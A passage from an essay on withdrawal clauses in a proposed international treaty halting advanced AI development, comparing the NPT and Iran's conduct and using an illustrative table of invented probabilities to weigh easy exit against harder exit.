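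Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined, a state that is at war when its twelve-month withdrawal notice expires remains bound until the war ends. Such a rule in the NPT would have made an Iranian notice in March 2026 much weaker leverage, and might have reduced the fear such a notice would have caused. It would also have kept Iran bound while one of the NPT's depositaries was bombing the country. Governments that expect to be attacked would not accept such a rule in an AI treaty, least of all if the treaty authorised the attacks.

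### The case for easy exit

All of these devices make leaving harder, which may discourage states from joining. Helfer's point that an exit clause draws in more states seems especially strong for AI, because governments are unsure how fast the technology will move. Finke expects them to revise their views of AI more often than in other fields and to want a plausible way out. He adds that a state with too little freedom inside the agreement is more likely to violate it. Iran's conduct since 2021 fits this only partly, because Iran violated its safeguards agreement even though it had an easy exit all along.

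Finke would still drop the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of building advanced AI. Members could sometimes leave even without the clause. The general law of treaties allows a state to withdraw if all the other parties agree, or if the parties evidently meant to allow it. In rare cases a state may also leave because of a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks an outsider overtaking the members might qualify.

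Invented numbers can illustrate the tradeoff in allowing an easy exit. Suppose that without an exit clause, there is a 50 percent chance that both leading powers sign a treaty, and a 5 percent chance each year afterwards that one of them openly breaks it. With an easy exit, the chance that both sign rises to 80 percent, but the yearly chance of losing one rises to 15 percent.

| Chance that the treaty exists and both powers are still in it | No exit clause | Easy exit |
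|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 percent | 80 percent |
| After 3 years | 43 percent | 49 percent |
| After 5 years | 39 percent | 35 percent |
| After 10 years | 30 percent | 16 percent |

Easy exit works better than harder exit for about four years, and worse after that. A drafter who wants a few years to prepare, as Finke does with his five-year term, might accept fairly easy exit. The MIRI researchers think the halt may have to last for decades, so for them the same numbers are a reason to make exit harder, even though fewer states would sign.

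The table's weakest assumption is that a treaty is intact as long as both powers remain in it. Iran has stayed in the NPT through two wars and ten withdrawal bills, so the treaty passes that test, but inspectors have access to only one Iranian power plant. An AI treaty could likewise reach its tenth year with all its members but no inspectors allowed into the data centres.
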